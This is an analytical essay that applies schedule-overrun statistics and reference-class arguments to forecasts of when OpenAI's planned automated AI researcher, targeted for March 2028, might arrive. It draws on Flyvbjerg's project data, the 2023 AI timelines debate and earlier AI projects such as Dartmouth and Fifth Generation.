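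How the reserve should change over time depends on whether outsiders would notice a failure. If OpenAI would announce a cancellation, silence means the project is continuing, and the remaining risk of cancellation need not grow. But if the concern is that OpenAI's approach cannot produce an automated AI researcher at all, and nobody can yet tell, each year without one makes that explanation more likely. Starting from 20%, its probability would reach 24% in March 2028, 47% by August 2030 (twice the planned duration) and 75% by January 2033 (three times the planned duration).

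That increase is faster when success was expected sooner. *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum discussion of work by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives an example about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A forecaster begins with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. If the forecaster otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which gives even odds of success in the first year of trying, the probability that AGI is impossible reaches 92% by 2020. If the forecaster instead assumes only a 1% chance of success in the first year, it reaches 29%, because decades of failure are less surprising when quick success was unlikely. For the same reason, a forecaster who trusts OpenAI's schedule should become pessimistic sooner if the date passes without success.

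The reserve applies only to OpenAI's project. Several companies are pursuing automated AI research, and another could succeed even after OpenAI had given up.

### Where to start the clock

With a median ratio of 1.5, the median delay is half the planned duration. Choosing a start date one month earlier therefore moves the median completion date half a month later. Whether OpenAI settled on its target in August or October 2025 would change the median by only a month, but other possible start dates are years apart.

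| Start | Planned months | Median | 90th percentile | Median, given no success by December 2026 | Chance of being on time, given the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone, September 2026 | 19 | January 2029 | February 2031 | January 2029 | 21% |
| Announcement, October 2025 | 29 | June 2029 | September 2032 | June 2029 | 20% |
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | 147 | May 2034 | December 2050 | March 2036 | 7% |

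Before any allowance for elapsed time, the chance of being on time is 21% in every row, because the target always corresponds to a ratio of 1.0. The start date determines how late a late project is likely to be and how much elapsed time counts as evidence. Counting from 2015, OpenAI has used 89% of the planned duration, and the distribution gave a 15% chance of success by this point. Ruling out those outcomes moves the median almost two years later.

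Most of the overrun data count from the decision to go ahead with a project. OpenAI has published no such decision for the automated AI researcher, so the best match is the October 2025 livestream, where it first publicly gave March 2028 as the target date.

The clock should restart in September 2026 only if OpenAI made a new estimate of the remaining work then. In a post on 6 September, it declared the intern goal met, which could count as completing a first phase, and repeated the March 2028 target. It had ten more months of experience than when it first set that date, but nothing in the post indicates that its researchers worked through the remaining tasks again and arrived at the same month. Restarting the clock whenever a company repeats a date would also give absurd results. If OpenAI repeated the target one month before it was due, the expected delay would shrink to two weeks.

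Ordinary software projects have the same difficulty. Managers at Landmark made 882 estimates for 121 completed projects, about seven each. The Shape of Code questions which schedule is meant when a project is said to have finished on schedule. The records do not show whether a later estimate reflected what the team had learned or only what its funders would accept.

OpenAI's founding is the weakest of the three starts. Counting from it treats all of the company's work on advanced AI since 2015 as one project, but nobody in December 2015 estimated that an automated AI researcher would take 147 months. OpenAI made its estimate in October 2025, when about 80% of that time had passed, and it estimated only the remaining 29 months. Ratios based on estimates made at the beginning of projects do not describe an estimate made so near the end.

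Davidson's method for forecasting AGI does use an early start. It treats each year of effort as a trial that could have succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* suggests 1956 as the first trial, because people arguably began trying seriously to build AGI then, and its absence before that is little evidence of how hard it is. That gives 65 failed trials by 2021. An early start is harmless in this method because it only adds failures to the count. In an overrun calculation, delays are measured as multiples of the planned duration, so an earlier start makes them longer. Counting from 1956 would put the median for OpenAI's target at about 2064.

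The overrun calculation also depends on the developer's plan, which Davidson's calculation doesn't use. One version of Davidson's calculation, published by Open Philanthropy, starts in 1956, assumes a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and gives AGI a 4% probability by 2036. The overrun calculation gives OpenAI's automated researcher an almost 99% probability of arriving before 2037, if the project finishes at all. AGI and an automated AI researcher are different goals, but most of the gap comes from using the plan. Multiplying the planned 29 months by any ordinary overrun ratio gives a fairly near date, so the method can correct a target that is too optimistic by a factor of two or three but does little to correct a baseless one.

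### What a fatter tail changes

The main alternative to the lognormal for the distribution of ratios is the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT projects that finished more than 8% late. The table compares this power law with the part of the illustrative lognormal above the same 8% threshold. The last two columns show how much longer, on average, a project still unfinished at each ratio would take, using OpenAI's 29 months as the planned duration.

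| Ratio | Date for OpenAI | Late projects beyond it, lognormal | Late projects beyond it, power law | Further delay, lognormal | Further delay, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | June 2029 | 67% | 47% | 25 months | 33 months |
| 2 | August 2030 | 38% | 24% | 24 months | 45 months |
| 3 | January 2033 | 11% | 10% | 25 months | 67 months |
| 5 | November 2037 | 1% | 3% | 28 months | 112 months |

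The lognormal gives moderate delays more probability than the power law does, but the power law gives more weight to durations beyond about three times the plan. The power law covers only late projects, so it cannot produce a full distribution by itself. One option is to use the lognormal for outcomes up to 8% late, keep its 74% chance of finishing later than that, and use the power law to spread that 74% over the longer delays.

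That replacement leaves the chance of being on time unchanged and moves the median earlier, from June 2029 to December 2028. The 90th percentile moves from September 2032 to January 2032. Both shifts are smaller than those from choosing a median ratio of 1.2 or 2.0. But the 99th percentile moves later, from June 2037 to October 2042. A forecaster can therefore discuss the middle of the distribution without settling the shape of its tail, but can't say much about the worst 1% of outcomes until that shape is settled.

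The mean is less reliable than the median. In Bernhardsson's dataset of software estimates, the median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.81. When he fitted a distribution that let the uncertainty vary from task to task, the median stayed at 1.0, but the 99th percentile was 32 times the estimate and the mean became infinite. He doubts that his one dataset is representative, and small tasks may behave differently from a 29-month programme. Still, his result shows that a mean can depend on outcomes far larger than any in the data.

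Forecasts differ most for a project that is already overdue. Under a power law, the expected further time is proportional to the time already taken. Cook gives it as t/(α − 1), where t is the elapsed time and α is the survival exponent. The schedule data have a survival exponent of 2.3, so a late project that has taken t times its planned duration can expect a further delay of t/1.3 planned durations, or about 1.5 at twice the plan. A few extreme cases raise the average, and half of the projects at twice the plan would finish within another 0.7 planned durations, or about 20 months for OpenAI.

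If a project planned for 79 days is still unfinished on day 600, the exponent from the IT schedules implies that it will need about another 460 days. A popular illustration from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*, quoted in *The character of prediction errors* (2013), exaggerates the expected remaining time for the same project, putting it at 1,590 days.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that expected remaining life is proportional to age only if lifetimes follow a power law. With the lognormal used here, the expected further delay stays close to two years whether the project has run for 1.5 or 3 times its planned duration.

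The monthly chance of completion explains the difference. Under the power law it falls continuously once a project is late, while under a lognormal it rises to a peak and then declines, as *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) notes in a study of how long stored facts stay current. For OpenAI's target, the lognormal gives a monthly chance of about 2.5% just after March 2028, rising to a peak of about 4.3% in early 2032. Both distributions imply that being well overdue does not mean a project is about to finish. For each month that passes without completion, the expected completion date moves later by about one month under the lognormal and about 1.8 months under the power law.

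## The case for stretching AI dates

The best-known argument for moving AI dates later relies on Hofstadter's law, not on overrun data. The law is "It always takes longer than you expect", and it is supposed to hold even for people who have allowed for it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined it in 1979 while discussing computer chess. People had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away.

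In April 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the start-up behind Google Docs, offered the law as a prior against the forecast in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* lists a few milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence and estimates the time between them. Newman objected that a short list leaves out work nobody has foreseen. A forgotten task can only add time, so the forecast date will be too early unless the estimates for the listed tasks are padded. He also argued that AI cannot speed up some parts of research.

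Hofstadter's law implies that forecast dates should be later but not how much later, and nobody can follow it literally, because every corrected date would need correcting again. Records of past overruns can provide an estimate of the delay. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. If it took 1.5 times as long, it would arrive in early 2028, and if it took twice as long, in early 2029.

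### Why doubts push a near date later

In 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written debate between forecasters who disagreed widely about when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The median estimates were four years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy; and 40 years for Ege Erdil of Epoch.

Cotra had several doubts about the four-year figure. Language models were much worse than people at picking up unfamiliar skills from a few examples. They behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs, a weakness that had held back self-driving cars for years after their vision systems seemed good enough. Companies had also been slow to turn models into products. She thought engineers could overcome all of this. But she argued that uncertainty on any point favours a timeline longer than four years, because there is little room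 for a shorter one. Another participant asked why the same wasn't true of twenty years. Cotra replied that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four.

An exercise in the debate shows how such doubts add up. Kokotajlo sketched a path in six stages, from a better model in early 2024 to superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He meant it as a thought experiment, and his median was about a year later. He then asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after each stage had happened on time. Cotra found the whole scenario plausible but began at 20%, while Kokotajlo began at 50%. Her estimate rose after successive stages to 28%, 37%, 50%, 75%, 87% and 100%. Giving each stage a 67% to 87% chance of happening on schedule would produce the same figures.

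Kokotajlo conceded part of the case. He had assumed that at least one lab would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", and the labs had been slower than that. "I think basically I fell for the planning fallacy", he wrote, and he also blamed too much faith in efficient markets. He was using the term loosely, since the planning fallacy concerns a person's own tasks and he was forecasting the work of a whole industry. But his admission is useful evidence for those who would stretch AI dates, because their argument depends on outside forecasters making the same kind of mistake as project managers.

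The participants disagreed about the size of the correction. Kokotajlo thought it should add about three years. Another participant thought it should multiply the forecast, and that adding a fixed number of years was a bad method without a strong reason specific to the field. Erdil gave an example of multiplying over decades. As he understood it, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it arrived in 2037, Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of the predicted 22, a ratio of 2.2.

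Kokotajlo defended the smaller correction by arguing that the planning fallacy affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not forecasts that extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for delays. This is a good defence of trend forecasts, but he added that the shorter AI timelines look more like lists of steps and the longer ones more like trends. By his own account, then, the correction applies to the early dates that Newman was criticising.

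He also said he had already made this adjustment. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, and he doubled the time to get his median of 2027. Doubling is at the top of the range of average overruns in the project records. Anyone who stretches his median by a further factor of 1.5 is assuming a total ratio of 3.0, which is above that range.

### Projects that claim to be exceptions

A lab can reply that nobody has built an automated AI researcher, so delays in other projects are irrelevant. Flyvbjerg's group has heard this kind of reply from many project managers and regards it as a warning sign. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) defines the bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as one of a kind. They may sincerely believe this, or they may say it to win support and funding, which new things attract more easily than copies do.

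The researchers asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The risk of going at least 76% over budget rose from about 1% for projects rated one to 37% for those rated ten. The researchers then searched for equivalents of the 59 projects rated seven or higher, and found an earlier or simultaneous one for every project. One manager in the Czech Republic who gave the top score was installing a standard warehouse package that the same company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

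Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not find the same result for schedules. Among the 108 projects with schedule data, the correlation between perceived uniqueness and delay was 0.05 (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), with a p-value of 0.52. A sample of that size could miss a weak link, but the study provides no evidence that teams who consider their projects unique finish later. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a 2025 magazine version of the study, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues warn managers that ignoring similar projects will probably make their own late, but they do not mention this null result.

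Even the link with cost may run the other way, with overspending affecting the ratings. The managers rated their projects after the projects had ended, and someone who has just overspent badly has a motive to call the project unlike any other. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out with their data, though they think it less likely.

The search for precedents for the 59 projects is more relevant to AI labs, because it suggests that a team's belief that its project is unique is poor evidence that it is. However, those projects included regulatory compliance at banks and replacing old systems, which other companies had done before. No company has completed an automated AI researcher.

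Flyvbjerg faced a similar case in the early 2000s, when a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear plants. No country had yet done this as a planned programme, and Flyvbjerg said he had no data and could not help. The official had noticed that his consultants put the cost risk below the recorded risk for ordinary roads and railways, which made no sense for a job that would take decades and that almost nobody had tried. The official proposed using the transport overruns as a minimum and revising the figure as experience accumulated, and Sweden adopted this as policy.

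If unprecedented work is no easier to schedule than familiar work, OpenAI's date should get at least the correction that an ordinary software schedule would get. The median ratio of actual to estimated duration at Landmark Graphics was 1.79, which would stretch OpenAI's 29 months to 52 and move the automated AI researcher to February 2030. This is probably the best use of the overrun records in the debate, because it does not require AI research to closely resemble software development. The assumption about unprecedented work seems safe for the spread of outcomes but less safe for the median, since people can also underestimate how fast a new technology will improve.

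A project can have many precedents and still finish on time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' own example of a project that only looked unique, the Apollo programme, met its deadline. NASA's leaders objected to people who treated Apollo as exceptional, and insisted that earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge and technology. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and NASA did so in July 1969.

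Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that managers who cannot find a precedent for a project divide it into parts that have one. Much of an AI lab's work can be divided this way. Data centres and their power supplies can be compared with other construction projects, and the software that runs experiments can be compared with other software projects. But there is no record of finished projects from which to estimate how long it takes to find training methods that work.

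### How one fault could delay everything

Ordinary ratios of 1.5 or 2.0 do not cover the worst cases. In a 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues explained these cases by spreading faults, an idea they took from models of forest fires, in which lightning hits one cluster of trees and the fire spreads to every cluster touching it.

They tested the idea with a simulated IT project of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no links to others, 150 had between one and five, and two were hubs with 25 and 75 links. In each run, the program picked one component at random and made it overrun by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every size equally likely. Every component linked to it, directly or through other components, then overran by the same amount.

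A fault confined to one component would raise the project's cost from 300 units to at most 580, or 1.93 times its budget. If an average fault of 140 units began in the larger hub and spread to its 75 neighbours, the project would cost more than 36 times its budget. Over 5,000 runs, the largest overruns fitted a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real IT costs.

The match is weaker than the two exponents suggest. The simulated tail begins at about 29 times the budget, while the real one begins at twice. Roughly a sixth of the simulated projects fell in the simulated tail, though this estimate is very imprecise. The curve the researchers fitted to real projects puts only about 0.3% of them that far over budget. The simulation therefore reproduces the slope of the tail but makes extreme overruns far too common.

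The researchers also chose the inputs that make a fat tail possible. They based the two hubs on earlier studies of company IT systems and took the upper limit of 280 from the worst overrun in their own data. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects, so the simulation shows only that spreading faults could produce such a tail.

It also models costs, and delays combine differently. If 76 components each go ten units over budget, the project goes 760 units over budget, but if 76 teams working in parallel are each ten weeks late, the project is only ten weeks late. Delays add up only when each task has to wait for the one before it. This may partly explain why recorded schedule overruns have a thinner tail than cost overruns.

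In a training and research pipeline, the lab's computing cluster, training code and main datasets are hubs that almost every experiment uses. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 followed a fault in one such hub, its research infrastructure. The stages of training a model also form a chain, so if researchers discover a flaw in the data late, they may have to repeat months of work.

But many experiments are independent, so the failure of one doesn't affect the others. Outsiders can't count the dependencies inside a frontier lab, so they can't use the simulation to estimate the chance of an extreme delay there.

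### Two earlier AI projects with plans

Two of the most famous planned projects in AI research disappointed people. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months in the summer of 1956. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. The proposers thought the main obstacle was writing the programs rather than a lack of computing power. *AI prediction case study 1* traces their confidence to confusing informal understanding with formal understanding. Because they could capture part of their informal understanding of certain concepts in a formal model, they seemed convinced that they could capture all of it.

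The size of Dartmouth's overrun, often cited as the largest in the history of AI, depends on what counts as finishing. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, and a generous judge could say that the summer produced one. If the goal was a machine that uses language fluently, the work took about 65 years instead of two months, a ratio of almost 400. McCarthy and colleagues also wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, so their goals overlap with OpenAI's.

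Japan's government and computer companies launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a programme of about ten years. *Aim of the Project*, the project's own description, promised a new kind of computer that would reason logically from stored knowledge using many processors at once, with a working prototype by the end. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

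A June 1992 New York Times report, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, judged that the Fifth Generation project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The approach had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had gone in another direction. Some specialists viewed the project much more favorably. In the same week, Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for achieving large gains from parallel processing.

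The Fifth Generation project closed in March 1993, after a final year of evaluation and improvement. Its overrun ratio was about 1.1, so it was hardly late. A programme with a fixed term tends to end when its money runs out, and any shortfall appears in what it delivers, which an overrun ratio does not measure. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 date in the same way, by announcing a system that does less than the company described in 2025. The Fifth Generation project also supports reserving some probability for an approach that never reaches its goal, but two projects that people remember for their disappointments are not enough to estimate how much.

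### Would the same reasoning have failed in 2020?

The main objection to stretching AI dates is that doing so would have produced bad forecasts in recent years. By 2025, AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could complete programming tasks that take experts hours. Someone who applied Hofstadter's law in 2020 would have dismissed a prediction of either.

Some participants in the 2023 debate later compared their expectations with events, which allows a more exact test. Cotra had helped fund tests of AI agents on tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected agents to master them in two to three years. By around the start of 2025, they seemed on course to take 1 to 1.5 years, about half the time she had expected. Erdil had guessed that the Olympiad gold might take five years, and it took less than two. He had also imagined individual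 labs earning about $30 billion a year after ten years, and one reviewer calculated that on current trends OpenAI would reach that figure in three. Cotra shortened her timelines substantially, and Erdil moved his estimate for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30.

These results count against a blanket correction. The lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median ratio of 1.5, gives a 1.4% chance of a ratio of 0.5 or less. With a median of 1.0 and the same spread, the chance is about 8%. Cotra's experience with the tests is therefore about six times as likely if such forecasts need no correction.

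The objection is weaker against a single date. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave some achievement a 50% chance of arriving by 2025. Stretching the forecast by a factor of 1.5 would have reduced that chance to about 21%, which is far from ruling the achievement out. If it arrived on time, that would favour the original forecast over the stretched one by 2.4 to 1. Several such successes would be stronger evidence, but not in proportion to their number, because they all depended on the same general progress in AI.

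Other predictions from those years were too early. Cotra said in 2023 that useful products had arrived later than she had expected. In her later review, she said she had again overestimated how much use people other than programmers would get from AI. She had expected agents to book flights and restaurants reliably before they could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. She also noted that some employees of AI companies had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, and applying Hofstadter's law would have correctly pushed those dates later.

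In the cases that Habryka and the participants discussed, AI tended to beat forecasts of test scores and to fall behind forecasts of finished systems in everyday use. An automated AI researcher has to do useful work inside a company, which puts it closer to the second group. Kokotajlo answers that labs will use such systems long before ordinary customers do, and that by then AI will do much of the tedious work of making them reliable. If he is right, the delays in consumer products are a poor guide to how long an automated AI researcher will take.

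## The case against treating AI labs as comparable projects

A critic can accept that large projects run late and still deny that dates for automated AI research should be pushed back for that reason. Some objections apply only to outside forecasters' median dates, while others also apply to OpenAI's target.

### Delays that a trend already contains

Applying an overrun multiplier to a forecast based on past AI progress can count the same delays twice. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every six months, and a forecaster expects a milestone after five more doublings, or 30 months. The six-month figure already includes delays from late chips, failed training runs and research methods that didn't work. If each doubling would have taken four months without those delays, five would take 20 months, so the 30-month forecast already includes an overrun factor of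 1.5. Multiplying by 1.5 again gives 45 months, which is 2.25 times the delay-free figure.

*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general version of this objection. According to the essay, an outside view helps by exposing either a gap in someone's model or a bias in the person using it. If the model already explains past data well, another outside view adds nothing, except for arguments about human bias, which can hold across very different fields. Kokotajlo's argument about Moore's law implies that this exception matters less for a fitted trend.

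However, most forecasters who extrapolate a trend also have to judge where on it the milestone falls and how much work it doesn't measure. Someone who reads 20 months off a trend and adds a guess of 10 months for making the system reliable should apply the overrun ratio only to the guess. With a ratio of 1.5, that gives 35 months, instead of the 45 months from applying it to the whole forecast. The trend could also slow down, for instance if labs could no longer afford larger computers, but forecasters can't estimate that risk from overrun records.

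The objection barely applies to OpenAI's March 2028 date, which the company announced as a goal, not as the end point of a fitted trend. Outsiders therefore have no reason to think the date already reflects past delays.

### When the first lab to finish sets the date

An overrun ratio describes one project, but several labs are trying to automate AI research, and for many purposes only the earliest success matters. Imagine three labs that all plan to finish in March 2028. Their delays are independent and follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median ratio of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. If F(x) is the probability that one lab has finished by ratio x, the probability that none of the three has finished is (1 − F(x))³. The median first finish is the ratio at which this equals one half:

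(1 − F(x))³ = 0.5, so 1 − F(x) = 0.794 and F(x) = 0.206

A normal distribution has 20.6% of its probability more than 0.82 standard deviations below the mean, which gives

x = 1.5 × exp(0.5 × (−0.82)) ≈ 1.0

Each lab has only a 21% chance of finishing on time, but the chance that at least one does is 50%. The median first finish is therefore on schedule, with no correction for overruns. With five labs, the median first finish would take 0.85 times the planned duration.

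The result depends on the labs' delays being independent, which they would not be. The labs train similar models with similar methods, rely on some of the same chip suppliers and could face the same government restrictions. The table shows how the result changes as causes shared by all three labs account for more of the variance in their delays (measured on the log scale).

| Variance from common causes | Median first finish, as a ratio | Date | Chance that at least one lab is on time |
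|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | March 2028 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.12 | July 2028 | 40% |
| 80% | 1.24 | October 2028 | 32% |
| All | 1.50 | June 2029 | 21% |

Even if common causes account for 80% of the variance in the labs' delays, the race between them removes about half of the median delay. Its effect on the worst outcomes is less certain because it depends on why labs fail. If each of the three labs had an independent 20% chance of never succeeding, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8%. If that 20% were the chance that a method they all use cannot work, the chance that all three failed would be 20%.

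The calculation also assumes that all three labs have the same target date. If OpenAI's two rivals were aiming for March 2029, the median date for the first lab to finish would be around October 2028, even if the labs' delays were independent.

The calculation is useful mainly for building an industry-wide forecast from individual companies' plans. It doesn't make OpenAI more likely to meet its own target. It also isn't a reason to move the AI Futures Project's medians earlier, because the Automated Coder milestone concerns a leading company and the project's forecasters can already take the number of competitors into account.

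### Releasing whatever is ready

An AI lab can release whatever model it has, while a dam can't hold back water until it is built. Critics can therefore argue that labs respond to problems by changing what they deliver instead of when they deliver it. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software. *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) covers 42 projects at Norwegian companies, using documented estimates and interviews with the managers. Nineteen teams used flexible methods, building the system in increments or successive versions. The other 23 worked sequentially, finishing each phase, such as design or programming, before starting the next.

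The flexible projects had a mean schedule overrun of 10%, compared with 15% for the sequential ones. The mean overruns in effort, measured in working hours, were 9% and 29%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues include these figures in their 2022 review of IT studies, but the figures aren't comparable with ordinary overrun ratios because the overrun is divided by the actual duration or effort instead of the estimate. By that measure, a project planned for 100 days that takes 200 is 50% late. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen also divide the overrun by the smaller of the estimated and actual figures, which gives the usual ratio for late projects. By this second measure, the mean schedule overruns were 14% for flexible projects and 34% for sequential ones, and the mean effort overruns were 24% and 55%.

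The difference in effort was statistically significant, but the difference in schedule was not (p = 0.36). The researchers think their sample was too small to detect a difference in schedule. The flexible teams did not succeed by dropping features, since managers in both groups reported delivering 106% of the planned functions on average. Managers of flexible projects more often credited clear requirements and good communication with clients. The projects were short, with a median duration of 131 days. The study is therefore weak evidence that flexible methods reduce delay.

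The researchers deliberately chose a fair test: all 42 projects had estimates for the whole job and an expected set of functions. This matters because some guides to flexible development tell teams to fix a deadline and produce whatever they can by then, and a team that does this is always on time.

A lab can apply the fixed-deadline method to its model releases, but research milestones would lose their meaning if treated the same way. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes AI companies as releasing minimal products while they pursue a far more general system. Narayanan agrees that this is their strategy, though he thinks they have had to work harder on products than they hoped. Punctual product releases are therefore poor evidence about when the general system will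 arrive.

### Building and discovering

Engineers who start a dam know that dams can be built, but if an automated AI researcher requires a method that nobody has found, a lab might find it next month, in twenty years or never. Cotra suggests that in 2015 OpenAI's founders probably imagined something like the invention of the nuclear bomb, with one big insight that they could develop and scale up. She says AI has not worked that way so far. But she considers it plausible that the field will end up fairly close to that model, and far from the opposite one, in which developers gather billions of data points for each job.

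In a simple model of discovery, the chance of success is the same every month, however long the search has lasted. If this model has the same median as the overrun calculation for OpenAI, June 2029, it makes both early and very late success more likely. The probability of success within half the planned time, counting from the announcement, is 21%, compared with 1.4% under the overrun calculation's lognormal distribution. The probability of success by March 2028 rises from 21% to 37%, but the 90th percentile moves from September 2032 to November 2037. A constant monthly chance is a crude assumption, since a lab may search faster as it gains staff, computers or help from AI.

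The discovery objection is therefore a reason to widen the forecast in both directions. It doesn't support trusting the March 2028 date, because a lab has even less basis for setting a date when it needs a method that hasn't been discovered yet.

The weight of the objection depends on how much of the remaining work is discovery. Cotra thinks labs hope that skills learned where data are plentiful will transfer to work where data are scarce. For example, after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real-world examples, rather than ten million, to become a machine learning engineer. If a lab achieved that, automation could arrive suddenly. Narayanan expects much of the learning to require real tasks in real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. If an AI learned a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, mostly inside the lab, he would count that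 as strong evidence against his view. The more the learning depends on real tasks, the more AI development resembles the long projects in the overrun records.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend comparisons even for inventions. At a conference for IT leaders, one participant argued that mobile texting had been unique, because its developers built the software in a few weeks and nobody foresaw how widely people would use it. Others answered that the telegraph, telephone and fax machine were forerunners, and that studying them would have prepared the inventors for slow adoption followed by rapid growth. This is a good reply about adoption, but studying those forerunners would not have predicted when someone would invent texting, and the AI forecasts concern the timing of an invention.

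### Who gains from an early date

If builders' overruns come partly from deliberate underestimates, they may be too large to use as a prior for AI labs. In Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg describes project approval as a beauty contest in which promoters understate the cost and schedule. Labs don't need a minister to approve their research in the same way, so they may have less reason to understate how long it will take.

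But labs do need investors, and Cotra thinks they put just enough effort into products to keep those investors excited for the next round of funding. An early date for automated research could also keep them excited. However, a promoter may need only one approval, after which a half-built railway is hard to abandon, while a lab that returns to investors every year or two has to explain the dates it missed. An early date could also alarm regulators. These pressures might make labs more careful than builders about the dates they give, but nobody has measured their effect.

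Bidding low affects software too. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen found that companies often gave clients different estimates from the ones their teams used internally, because they wanted to win the contract. Their analysis used the internal estimates. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a public announcement, and outsiders can't compare it with an internal schedule. The modest delays they found in Norwegian projects may therefore understate the delay to expect from an announced date.

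Flyvbjerg argues that a forecaster doesn't need to know why past estimates were too low. A reference class records what happened, so a forecast based on it corrects for both honest optimism and deliberate understatement. This works only if these biases are about as strong in the new case as in the reference class. If labs exaggerate more than the organisations in the IT records did, a median ratio of 1.5 is too small.

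Independent forecasters have no contract to win, but a selection effect could still bias their forecasts. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes one such effect. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to consider it important, so they are more likely to join the communities that discuss AI timelines. A forecaster could reasonably move a date later to correct for this, but the overrun records can't be used to set the size of the correction because they measure a different bias.

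### The dispute over reference classes

Anyone who rejects dams and payroll systems as comparisons for AI labs still has to decide what else to use, if anything. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from October 2005, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

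Yudkowsky (2005) replied that no past cases were similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, as if the same process had produced each case separately. The Israeli curriculum team had an obvious reference class in other curriculum teams, but for AI, people would choose an analogy after deciding what they wanted to conclude.

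Hanson suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor considered unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a collection would show. No such list existed, so whoever compiled one would have to judge which cases belonged. Yudkowsky also asked why Hanson chose this category rather than predictions by people whose names end in "N".

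Hanson (2005) replied that Kahneman and Lovallo, who warned against treating each problem as unique, set no such strict condition. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. For instance, simple linear formulas often predict better than sophisticated human intuition.

Hanson's own reference class for advanced AI was the series of abrupt transitions to much faster economic growth that he describes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. By his figures, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the population of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a coming era when the economy would double every week or two. A LessWrong contributor instead classed such expectations with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had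 never come true.

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* calls this kind of dispute over which reference class applies "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would expect an enormous change. He added that whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it resembled their class. He preferred to reason about causes, even though the resulting predictions would be vague.

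He did accept the outside view for homework. If students who expected to finish about ten days early have repeatedly finished a day or two early, a student who now expects to finish eight days early will probably also finish a day or two early. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws, because the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum.

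The overrun records meet Yudkowsky's standard better than Hanson's growth eras do. They contain hundreds of projects, and researchers collected them for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody could have picked the cases to produce a particular AI date. They also cover work as different as dams, reactors and IT systems, yet most of the average schedule ratios fall between 1.2 and 2.0, which makes it more plausible that an AI lab's would too. But the builders generally knew that what they were building could be built. If a lab doesn't know that its system can be built, it differs from all of these projects in a way that they don't differ from each other. This seems the hardest objection to answer with more overrun data.

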